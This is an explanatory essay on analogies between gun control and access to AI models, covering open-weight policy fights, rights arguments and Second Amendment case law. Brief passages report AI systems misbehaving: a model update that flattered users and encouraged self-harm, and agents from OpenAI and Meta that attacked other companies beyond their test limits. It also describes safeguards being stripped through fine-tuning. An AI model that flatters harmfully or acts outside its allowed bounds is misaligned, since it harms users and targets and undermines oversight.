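# Gun-control analogies in the debate over access to AI

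## What is being compared when AI is likened to guns?

Gun-control analogies compare the rules for firearms with possible rules for artificial intelligence. People use them to argue about who should be able to use, download and modify powerful AI models. Some writers liken a model to a weapon to justify licences, checks or secrecy. Others start from the right to own a gun and conclude that governments should leave AI in private hands. Most of the material is American because the United States has both a constitutional right to arms and many of the companies that build the models. Writers in Bulgaria, South Korea and Australia have also used the comparison.

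### Closed and open-weight models

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge quantities of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the debate over access is largely about who may have the file.

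The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests to it over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can ask customers who they are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model from everyone at once. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an extreme case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

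An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source". *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that this name is misleading because a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data, as Meta did with its Llama models. Without that data, outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

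Developers of both kinds of model try to prevent harmful use with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, and add separate filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, mostly has ordinary uses. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a general-purpose model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. But fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse, or add abilities that the developer left out.

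Safeguards protect much less once a model's weights are public. A user who runs the model can leave the separate filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Removing the trained refusals takes more work, but Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

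The difference between open and closed models is one of degree, because users can also trick closed models into giving harmful answers, with prompts known as jailbreaks. Many people who download a model have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip its safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report's concern is with the few who are highly motivated to do so.

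The developer of an open-weight model loses the most control in monitoring. The model runs on someone else's computer, the developer doesn't receive users' requests, and a correction reaches a copy only if its holder installs it. A firm that hosts an open-weight model can watch its own customers, but a customer it turns away can run the same file elsewhere. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

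NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open-weight models, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but denies that prohibition is the right response.

### Gun law in the United States

American gun law combines a right with a list of exclusions. The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms", and since 2008 the Supreme Court has read it as a right of individuals, not only militias. Federal law bars certain people from having guns, including those convicted of serious crimes. Licensed dealers must run a background check before handing a gun to a buyer, but federal law does not require this of a private person who occasionally sells a gun. Some weapons are very hard to obtain legally. Owners must register machine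 guns with the federal government, and civilians cannot buy one made after May 1986. Owning an ordinary rifle or pistol requires no federal licence. States add their own rules, which differ widely.

Lawyers also discuss AI built into firearms, as in Weaver's *Everything Is Not Terminator Ai and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment* (2022). In the debate over access, people instead compare the AI model itself to a gun.

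### Who draws the comparison

*AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (Dobrev, 2018) makes an early and unusually blunt version of the comparison. Dobrev, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, was responding to people such as the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had supported open algorithms. Dobrev argues that we do not let children play with machine guns, although a child with one could shoot perhaps a hundred people at most, and that a child in command of an advanced AI could do far more harm. Being unable to build either would not stop the child from using one, since a machine gun fires at the pull of a trigger and Dobrev expects a finished AI program to be just as easy to use.

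Dobrev also argues that if a good manual would let a teenager assemble a machine gun, the manual needs restricting, and so do articles that describe AI algorithms. A program does nothing without a computer to run it, so Dobrev asks whether people should need a licence for a computer as they do for a firearm. Dobrev's conclusion goes further, calling for articles on AI to be classified, for only responsible people to be allowed to research it, and even for all computers to be locked.

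Part of Dobrev's comparison is outdated. Dobrev pictured AI as an algorithm that a competent programmer could write from a published article. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls holding a similar view in 2016, when OpenAI first planned to be open, before people understood how much depends on training and computing power. People who download a model today can use it, but that does not enable them to build a better one. The licence comparison sounds like an extension of normal practice in a country that licenses every gun owner, but not in much of the United States. Dobrev's gravest fear, an AI that escapes human control altogether, has no counterpart in firearms, so the machine-gun comparison supports only the part of the case that concerns misuse by people.

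In *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, a short forum post that drew no replies, Lee (2025) treats guns as easier to control than open-source AI. Authorities can track a firearm, license its owner and revoke the licence, Lee writes, but nobody can retract a released model. On this view, AI needs controls at least as strict as those on guns, though such controls may not be possible.

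Gun-rights and technology writers also use the comparison to defend access to technology. "Guns and tech are cut from the same cloth," writes Boyle (2025) in *The Right to Bear Technology*, an essay that first appeared in The Free Press and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished on its own site. In *OSD 384*, a 2026 newsletter, the gun-rights group Open Source Defense argues that defenders of technology usually appeal to freedom of speech, but that the Second Amendment fits better as technology grows more dangerous, because it embraces the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralised. The group thus claims protection for technology while accepting that it is dangerous, whereas most defenders of open models play down the danger.

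*The Authoritarian Mind*, published in Shooting News Weekly, makes a more practical comparison. It replies to a campaign to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at every task, and predicts that bans on AI will fail as bans on guns do. It cites 3D-printed firearms as proof that pressure on large manufacturers cannot contain a technology for ever. The article concedes that regulation might work for a while, since big data centres are as hard to hide as an illegal gun factory, and favours keeping AI away from dams, power plants and, in most situations, weapons. One reader complained that a God-given right did not belong in the same argument as software.

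### The exchange of summer 2026

These pieces were scattered until July 2026, when the question became urgent in Washington. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model, Kimi K3. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes the ensuing fight as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. The Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA organised the open letter of 24 July opposing the idea. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google signed some days late, which left Anthropic conspicuous for not having signed.

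A week after the letter, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe 2026), which also ran in Open Forum as *Balance of terror*. It begins with the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Wroe calls this an ideological principle, not a policy for reducing harm, "as gun death statistics show". Wroe then asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. Wroe thinks this is roughly what some Silicon Valley figures propose for advanced AI, above all Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had just published an essay on the balance of power as a basis for safety.

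Tom Knighton replied the next day on Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site. *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere* (Knighton, 2026) attacks the premise about guns. Knighton writes that statistics on gun deaths lump together suicides, homicides, accidents and justified killings, and leave out the times people use guns to defend themselves, which he believes are far more numerous. He concludes that if this is the best argument against wide access to AI, then everyone should have it, "even our pets".

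Knighton accepts that AI is like a gun but reaches the opposite conclusion to Wroe's, because they disagree about what guns do. An analogy is a poor way to persuade in such a case, because it works only on people who already share the writer's opinion of the familiar thing, here guns. Knighton is right that the total number of gun deaths combines very different kinds of death, but they are all still deaths, and pointing out the differences is not enough to show that guns protect people on balance.

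Wroe's case does not depend on the slogan, because he also makes arguments that need no premise about American guns. He argues that strategists spent whole careers keeping the nuclear standoff stable with essentially two players, that billions of players make stability far less certain, and that the world might suffer a period of "cyber and other security carnage" before reaching any balance. He grants that AI is more than a weapon and could help with some of humanity's greatest problems, and he too wants it widely distributed, under the rules of elected governments.

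By the time of Alexander's August survey, supporters of open weights were saying that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", adapted from an old gun-rights slogan. Alexander calls them the "good guy with an AI" people. The slogans contain two claims that are easy to confuse: that criminals will get open-weight models whatever the law says, and that law-abiding people can defend themselves with the same models. Either could be true without the other. For example, a ban might fail to disarm criminals even if AI were useless for defence.

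In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the underlying conflict as one between freedom and gatekeeping. A model on a person's own machine is property that no company can take back or restrict, and Alexander thinks this could one day separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". For the same reason, no one can stop a criminal from using it. Alexander found nobody who would admit to leading the camp opposed to open weights. Some in the administration leaned against them out of concern about China but did not explicitly ask for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations stayed quietly neutral. Alexander is also neutral, and expects governments to act after the first serious incident in any case.

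### How to test the analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that an argument from analogy starts with accepted similarities between two things and infers a further one. The gun analogy argues, roughly, that the law ought to treat guns in a certain way because they have certain features, and that it ought to treat AI models the same way because they share those features. A similarity between guns and AI models therefore supports a similar AI law only if it is relevant to the reason for the gun law.

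Whether a difference matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. A gun is a metal object, while a model is a file. This is irrelevant to whether misuse can hurt bystanders, but it may determine whether the police can confiscate the thing. The comparison can therefore hold for one conclusion and fail for another. Kemerling, in an online guide to philosophy, adds that an analogy is stronger when its conclusion is modest. A proposal that some users should show identification before they get a model's most dangerous capabilities needs much less support from the comparison than Dobrev's proposal to lock every computer.

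Even a good analogy is fairly weak evidence. Easwaran, in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on analogy, observes that people typically reason by analogy about matters they do not yet understand well enough to use firmer methods. Direct evidence about AI, where it exists, should therefore count for more than any analogy with guns.

Nuclear technology is another model for AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Critics of those works object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. The same objection applies to guns. Hatz replies that the differences can also be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. The choice of comparison still affects where the debate starts, since no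 private person may own a nuclear weapon but millions of Americans own guns by right.

The arguments about guns and AI rest on five features, including a right to access, harm to others and defensive value. The arguments of Boyle and Open Source Defense require a legal or moral reason why a person's access to AI deserves the protection that American law gives to arms. Those of Dobrev and Wroe require that misuse by a few does serious harm to people who had no say in the matter. Knighton's side relies on defensive value, as do the signatories of the NVIDIA letter, who don't mention guns but write that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

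The outlaw slogan and Lee's worry both concern controllability, or whether a law could keep a model from the people the law is meant to exclude. The remaining feature is responsibility. If someone alters a downloaded model and does harm with it, the blame might fall on that person, on the site that hosted the file or on the company that trained the model. Gun law has to divide blame among shooters, sellers and manufacturers, and its answers are useful for AI only to the extent that those roles match the roles of user, host and developer.

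## Why do some people hold that access to AI should be a civil right?

A government can drop a policy whenever it finds a better one, but it needs an unusually strong reason to restrict a right, even when the restriction would do some good. The moral arguments for a right to AI appeal to self-defence, the need for a check on powerful institutions and the independence that comes from owning a tool. These arguments don't depend on how American courts would rule, since a constitution can omit rights that people ought to have or protect ones they ought not to have.

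### The means of self-defence

The philosopher Michael Huemer sets out a careful version of the self-defence argument for guns in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003). He starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, under which people may do as they like unless there is a reason they may not. He argues that owning a gun harms nobody by itself. It makes some crimes easier, but the law does not normally forbid a thing for that reason alone when the crime would take a separate decision. Huemer concludes that people have a prima facie right to own a gun, which always carries some weight but which strong enough reasons can override.

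Huemer argues that this right is weighty because the right to defend oneself is very important and a ban on guns would seriously violate it. To support the second claim, he imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for a gun beside the bed, but an accomplice grabs it and runs off, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer expects us to judge the accomplice's act as close to murder, even though he never touched the victim. A government that confiscates everyone's guns, he argues, does the same to those citizens who would have used theirs to survive. In his view, not knowing who those citizens are doesn't excuse the government, just as someone who ties up a family where wolves roam isn't excused by not knowing which of them the wolves will eat.

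Most people think a judge must not condemn an innocent defendant to death to prevent a riot that would kill several others. If disarming people is morally comparable to murder, then a gun ban that prevented only somewhat more deaths than it caused would also be wrong. On Huemer's view, it would have to prevent many times as many deaths as it caused.

In *Gun Control*, Hugh LaFollette (2000) had already denied that guns deserve this much protection. He reserves fundamental rights for interests, such as freedom of speech, that matter to anyone's chance of a good life, whatever else that person wants. He argues that a gun is only a means to safety, and that if every means to a fundamental interest were a fundamental right, most of what people do would qualify. LaFollette does accept a weaker right to own guns, like the right to drink alcohol, which the state may limit if it can show that the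 limit protects other people, as drink-driving laws do.

Jeff McMahan disputes the story of the accomplice in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*. He argues that the right to self-defence rests on a deeper right to physical security, so a ban that leaves people safer respects the deeper right. Prisoners live among violent people, but he says the state does not violate their rights by denying them guns if each of them is safer with guards than in a prison full of armed inmates. Huemer (2016), in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, answers that a gun ban would not make each person safer. For example, a woman whose estranged husband has threatened to kill her needs a gun whether or not he has one, because he is fifty pounds heavier than she is.

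Crummett and Swenson give the most convincing reply to this in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*. They accept that a ban could lead to this woman's death, but point out that a government making laws for a whole country rarely knows who will be in her position. They borrow an example in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a bridge into its path. Each of the six is inside a closed suitcase, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so anyone who cared about all six would push. By the same reasoning, a gun law that improves everyone's chances, as far as the government can tell, does not wrong the few who turn out worse off. Crummett and Swenson want the government to make whatever provision it can for people who face special danger.

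Huemer's opening step is stronger for AI than for guns, because running a model on one's own computer harms nobody and a model has far more innocent uses than a gun. LaFollette calls guns inherently dangerous because people design them to cause harm, and contrasts them with cars, which kill many people but exist for transport. A general-purpose model is more like the car. Huemer also holds that a gun ban would seriously wrong enthusiasts because recreational shooting is central to how they have chosen to live. Someone who writes, studies and runs a business with AI could say much the same about an AI ban.

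The comparison with murder fits less well. It relies on the right to life, whereas most victims of hacking lose money or privacy. The threatened woman also needs to have the gun herself, but a person whose phone has a security flaw usually needs the manufacturer to fix it. A government could therefore keep the most dangerous hacking abilities from the general public without taking them away from the people who do most of the defensive work.

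AI companies already do something like this through verified access, giving the most dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (August 2026), a column by Casey Newton, reports that OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected cyber defenders and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with Mythos. This resembles the special provision that Crummett and Swenson ask for. It could still fail the owner of a small website or the volunteer who maintains a little-known program, if they never get on the list. But these users' complaint would be about who qualifies, and Huemer built his standard for a total ban, which hardly anyone proposes for AI.

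### A check on the powerful

Boyle argues that rights survive only if someone has the strength to defend them, and that technology is strength, so Americans need the freedom to build and use it. She writes that the First Amendment is what Americans stand for and that the Second is how they enforce it, and she calls technology the "enforcement layer" for rights. She concedes that the Constitution contains no general right to technology, and treats it as part of the national ethos instead.

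Most of her evidence comes from the history of Silicon Valley. In 1960 Lockheed, which made the Polaris missile, had six times as many employees there as Hewlett-Packard, and in 1965 the Defense Department bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits. This is good evidence that military money built much of the American computer industry. But Polaris missiles protected Americans from the Soviet Union, not from their own government. Companies that arm the government make it stronger relative to its citizens, so their history is an odd basis for a personal right against the state.

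Open Source Defense stays closer to the traditional case for gun rights. In July 2026, after a government order had taken Anthropic's Fable model away from the public for 20 days, the group argued that AI is as important to individual freedom as guns, and that creating, selling, buying and possessing it should have similar protection. It said the AI companies should have sued the government instead of cooperating, and that if such cooperation becomes normal, it will damage freedom more than any gun law.

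When critics object that dangerous technology does harm, supporters of a right to AI access reply that the good effects of spreading it will solve the bad ones. Their main precedent is the internet, which produced enormous wealth under light regulation. This shows that light regulation can bring economic benefits, but it is weak evidence about whether the victims of a more dangerous technology could protect themselves. That depends on how attack and defence compare rather than on anyone's rights.

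Three years earlier, Jeremy Howard had worried about companies as much as governments. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a proposal for safety standards and licences for the most advanced models. Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. The few people with the full model would then have enormous power over everyone else, and the ruthless would bribe, steal or spend their way into joining them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses. He asked "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?", just as Enlightenment thinkers had asked what would happen if everyone got an education and the vote.

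The gap Howard feared has partly opened, since AI companies now keep some of their strongest models for selected users. Other parts of the essay are out of date. Howard argued that there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. He also held that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Platformer reports that in the summer of 2026, an agent OpenAI was running internally attacked the AI company Hugging Face, when it should have stayed inside a test environment.

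### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg took up the same theme that summer, first in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), and then at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published on 10 August. The timing was awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company only days before, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

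Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however well it was designed. But people with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democracies, so he concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes similar arguments about cybersecurity and business.

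He also appeals to rights, writing that people in a liberal democracy naturally hold all rights and agree to limit some of them for the common good. They should therefore face restrictions on personal superintelligence only "when truly required", he argues, but he does not say when that would be.

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He asks for "additional humility" because history offers few precedents. He also observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them. He thinks companies should keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments should control the physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

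This exception matters because companies normally reduce a model's biological risk by limiting what users can do with it, so Zuckerberg does not rely on balance alone where failure could be worst. Newton objects in Platformer that the essay never explains how to handle a harm that we can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable when harms start small, but inadequate if the first could be very large. The courtroom comparison also makes balance look easier to achieve than it is. Lawyers argue before a judge, under rules, and a good lawyer on one side offsets a good lawyer on the other. Someone who releases a virus is not bound by such rules, and whether well-meaning users could stop them depends on how attack compares with defence, which the lawyer example doesn't show.

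Zuckerberg's reassurances about crime also weaken the idea that access to AI can be a check on government. He expects defenders such as the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, which would let them get more intelligence out of the same models, and sometimes to have better models too. But they would have the same advantage over a protester or a journalist. He would also give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the finished ones. Private wealth would also affect access. Meta plans to sell extra computing power by auction, where a large firm can outbid a household, so some people would have many superintelligent lawyers even if everyone had one.

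The claim that private guns protect Americans from tyranny has a similar problem. LaFollette argues in *Controlling Guns* that it shows "either too much or too little". He points out that a few citizens with rifles are unlikely to stop a dictator who has a modern army. They would need heavier weapons, and he thinks most people would rather risk oppression than let all their neighbours own howitzers or tactical nuclear weapons. If the aim is only to make oppression harder, a law could still achieve it while abolishing handguns and requiring owners to lock up their rifles.

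The economics blogger Noah Smith explains why no government would let private parties have weapons that could defeat it. His Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (March 2026) concerns a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. Smith argues that if a private militia can beat the state, the state can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe, so every state must have a monopoly on the use of force. That is why the Second Amendment lets Americans own guns but not nuclear bombs. Many people in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, and Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect any state that foresees this to leave AI in private hands.

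Smith's argument about force is better as a prediction of what governments will do than as an account of what they are entitled to do. He accuses the Trump administration of "persecution and lawlessness", and citizens who agree have good reason to want some power outside its control. He also fears that a few companies will rule the world through private superintelligences, which is the outcome Howard and Zuckerberg want to prevent. But their remedy, wide access, alarms him too. He expects AI agents to become more powerful than any gun, and he objects that the public already has them with almost no oversight. His argument also implies a limit on any right to AI, because the public could use AI to check the government by force only if it had systems that could beat the state, and no state will grant a right to those.

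AI could still give people a more modest check on government. Newspapers, courts and voters restrain governments that they could never defeat in battle, and AI could help people search official records, contest a tax bill or expose illegal surveillance. None of this requires a model that can hack a power station, and a service that runs on a company's servers is enough for most of it. But the government can force such a service offline, as it did with Fable, so people who want to hold the government to account would be wise to keep access to some capable open-weight models, though these need not be the most powerful ones.

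### Owning a model instead of renting one

The argument for independence applies even if nobody is a tyrant. Its supporters expect people to rely on AI for much of what they do. They argue that someone who relies on a tool that another party can alter, watch or withdraw is not independent, and that a model on the user's own machine is safe from all three. Scott Alexander's contrast between yeomen and serfs in Astral Codex Ten rests on this idea.

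NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July 2026 open letter make a business version of the same case. They say that organisations want to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid being locked into a single provider, and they warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026). The letter is more about competition and American leadership than about rights, and one can accept nearly all of it as good policy without thinking that anyone has a right to a model.

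The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that the worry about dependence is realistic. The Next Web describes the shutdown order as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips, and reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against it within three days. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they relied on, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it.

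A downloaded model gives only partial independence. The largest models need expensive hardware, and people who can't afford it must rent a machine from a company that can also close their accounts. They are still better off than customers of a closed model, because they can move the same model to another host. People who rely on downloaded models also give up some quality at present, since Alexander puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones.

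Alexander thinks there are other ways to stay independent, though fewer and harder ones. Zuckerberg offers part of one. He praises open source, but he mostly promises a service on Meta's servers, free to billions of people, with a private mode in which even Meta could not see what they do. This would satisfy his argument about balance, which requires only that everyone can use the technology. It would not make users fully independent, because Meta could still change the model or shut it off. The private mode would also give up the monitoring that makes closed models easier to police, so it would share one of the main risks of open weights without giving users ownership.

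A law could instead limit when an AI company may cut off a customer, as utility regulation does for electricity and telephone companies. This would protect people who will never own the hardware to run a large model. Open Source Defense, which warns AI companies against ending up like telephone companies, would strongly oppose the idea.

### Who profits from access, and who from restriction

Many of those who argue for access stand to gain from it. Andreessen Horowitz, which republished Boyle's essay and signed the open letter, invests in technology companies. Open Source Defense makes small investments in companies that promote decentralisation. NVIDIA sells the chips used to run models, no matter who made the models. Meta does not depend on selling access to its models. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving away Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's (Nolan,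 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

Newton finds that the proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely match Meta's interests. The proposals include faster construction of data centres, looser rules on training data and legal protection for distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Newton also discloses a connection of his own at the top of the column, which is that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

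Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios identified it as the only leading AI lab that had declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights expand access and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, tighter controls on chips for China, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

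These measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Testing could also keep a powerful open-weight model off the market without a formal ban, because the industry expects such models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, as Astral Codex Ten notes. But Amodei opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, even though it would have helped Anthropic quite directly. Commercial interests also don't explain everyone's position, since OpenAI and Google depend on closed models too, but they signed the letter.

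Zuckerberg's changing position on open source shows how much access to AI depends on what companies decide. In 2024 he called open source necessary for a positive AI future. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", and in August 2026 he promised to resume releasing some open models. McMahan observes that gun-rights advocates typically say the state must not take people's guns away, but do not ask it to supply them. A right to AI modelled on gun rights would likewise stop the government from confiscating a downloaded model, but it would not oblige Meta or anyone else to release one.

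## Does the US Constitution protect AI models as it protects arms?

Open Source Defense would rather defend AI under the Second Amendment, but it concedes that the only mainstream legal argument for leaving technology alone rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The group cites no case in which a judge treated software as an arm. Whether a judge could do so depends mainly on four Supreme Court decisions.

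### Four gun cases

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on keeping handguns at home. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, took the meaning of "arms" from eighteenth-century dictionaries, which defined the word to include both weapons of offence and armour. He concluded that it covers any weapons or armour a person can carry, including weapons invented since 1791.

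The amendment does not protect every such weapon. Reason's *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans* (2026) explains that Scalia looked to the traditional militia, whose members brought their own guns. He inferred that the amendment protects weapons "in common use at the time" for lawful purposes like self-defence, and he thought an old tradition of bans on carrying "dangerous and unusual weapons" supported this limit. Lawyers call this the common-use test. Handguns passed it because Americans prefer them for self-defence, even though murderers also prefer them. Scalia added that bans on gun ownership by felons and conditions on the commercial sale of guns are presumptively lawful.

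*Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) concerned a newer weapon, a stun gun that Jaime Caetano carried for protection against a violent former boyfriend. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld her conviction, partly because stun guns were not in common use when the Second Amendment was adopted. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. In a separate opinion, Justice Samuel Alito cited an estimate that 200,000 civilians owned stun guns, and he treated the weapons as widely owned. AI's newness would therefore not defeat a Second Amendment claim, and on Alito's view the number of owners would not have to be enormous.

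In most disputes over constitutional rights, a judge weighs the government's reasons for a restriction against the burden on the right. Under strict scrutiny, the most demanding ordinary version of this test, the government must show that it has narrowly tailored the restriction to a compelling interest. *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) ended this weighing for gun laws. A judge now asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its law fits the nation's historical tradition of firearm regulation. The government doesn't need to find an identical old law, only one that limited the right to a similar extent and for a similar reason. The majority acknowledged that "dramatic technological changes" might require a more nuanced approach.

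Two years later, *United States v. Rahimi* made the historical test easier to meet. Zackey Rahimi was under a restraining order for violence against his girlfriend, so federal law barred him from having a gun. No founding-era law did quite this. The Court upheld the ban eight to one because early American law had let judges demand a bond from people who threatened others and punish those who terrorised the public with weapons. The modern law only had to follow the same principle, that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety.

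### Can a rifle be too popular to ban?

The Supreme Court is considering how much a weapon's popularity counts. On 2 December 2026 it heard challenges to bans on AR-15s and similar rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. These semi-automatic rifles fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. The Court is expected to rule by summer 2027, as Bragg reports in *Supreme Court asks* (2026).

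Peter Patterson, for the challengers, argued that a government can't ban rifles that millions of people own for lawful purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, defending the bans, argued that legislatures should be free to prohibit any "unusually dangerous" weapon, however popular, if its technical capabilities set it apart from other arms. Both sides can find support in Bragg's statistics. Assault weapons were present in about 30 per cent of fatal public mass shootings from 1966 to 2023. But rifles of all kinds were used in only 3 per cent of gun killings reported as murder or non-negligent manslaughter in 2024, while handguns were used in 53 per cent. The rifles look much more dangerous if one counts massacres than if one counts all killings. Judges would face the same difficulty with an AI model whose misuse was mostly petty fraud but might, very rarely, enable a catastrophe.

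Justice Amy Coney Barrett pressed both lawyers. She told Patterson that his argument left legislatures few ways to respond to mass shootings. She then told Prelogar that semi-automatic handguns, which *Heller* protects, share many of the features said to make AR-15s dangerous, according to Gooding (2026), in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*. Reason counts her among at least five justices who seemed inclined to strike down the bans. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, was less sure and thought neither she nor Chief Justice John Roberts seemed willing to embrace the challengers' arguments.

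Lower courts have also split. Several federal appeals courts have upheld bans of this kind, but the full Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's in July 2026, as Reason's *New Jersey's bans on commonly owned rifles and magazines are unconstitutional* (2026) reports. Some judges in that case said the framers of the Constitution could not have foreseen recent technological advances, according to Law360's *Full 3rd. Circ. Wipes Out New Jersey Assault Weapons Ban*. However, the Third Circuit has also upheld the federal ban on machine guns, as Law360's *Machine Guns, Silencers Aren't Protected By 2nd Amendment* reports.

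### Is a model an arm?

A general-purpose model would probably not qualify as an arm, which is the first step in a Second Amendment claim. People can use a car or a kitchen knife to hurt someone, but nobody thinks this gives car owners a Second Amendment right to drive. *Heller* describes arms as things people carry to be ready for a confrontation, and most people use a model to write, study or program. An AI company that wanted the amendment's protection would have to persuade a judge that its product is a weapon, which most AI companies would be very reluctant to do. That argument would also give the government a reason to regulate the product.

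A model specialised in hacking is a better candidate for protection as an arm. The federal government has treated some software as a munition in export regulations, though that does not settle what "arms" means in the Constitution. Such a model could also help its owner find and fix security weaknesses, a defensive use that resembles armour, which the dictionaries Scalia cited in *Heller* count as arms. But the right in *Heller* is to self-defence against violence, and federal law generally forbids victims of hacking from breaking into the attacker's computer. The model's lawful uses are mostly testing one's own systems or those of a consenting client. Even if a judge accepted that the model was an arm, the government would argue that it was dangerous and unusual. Verified access would make this argument easier by keeping the number of users small.

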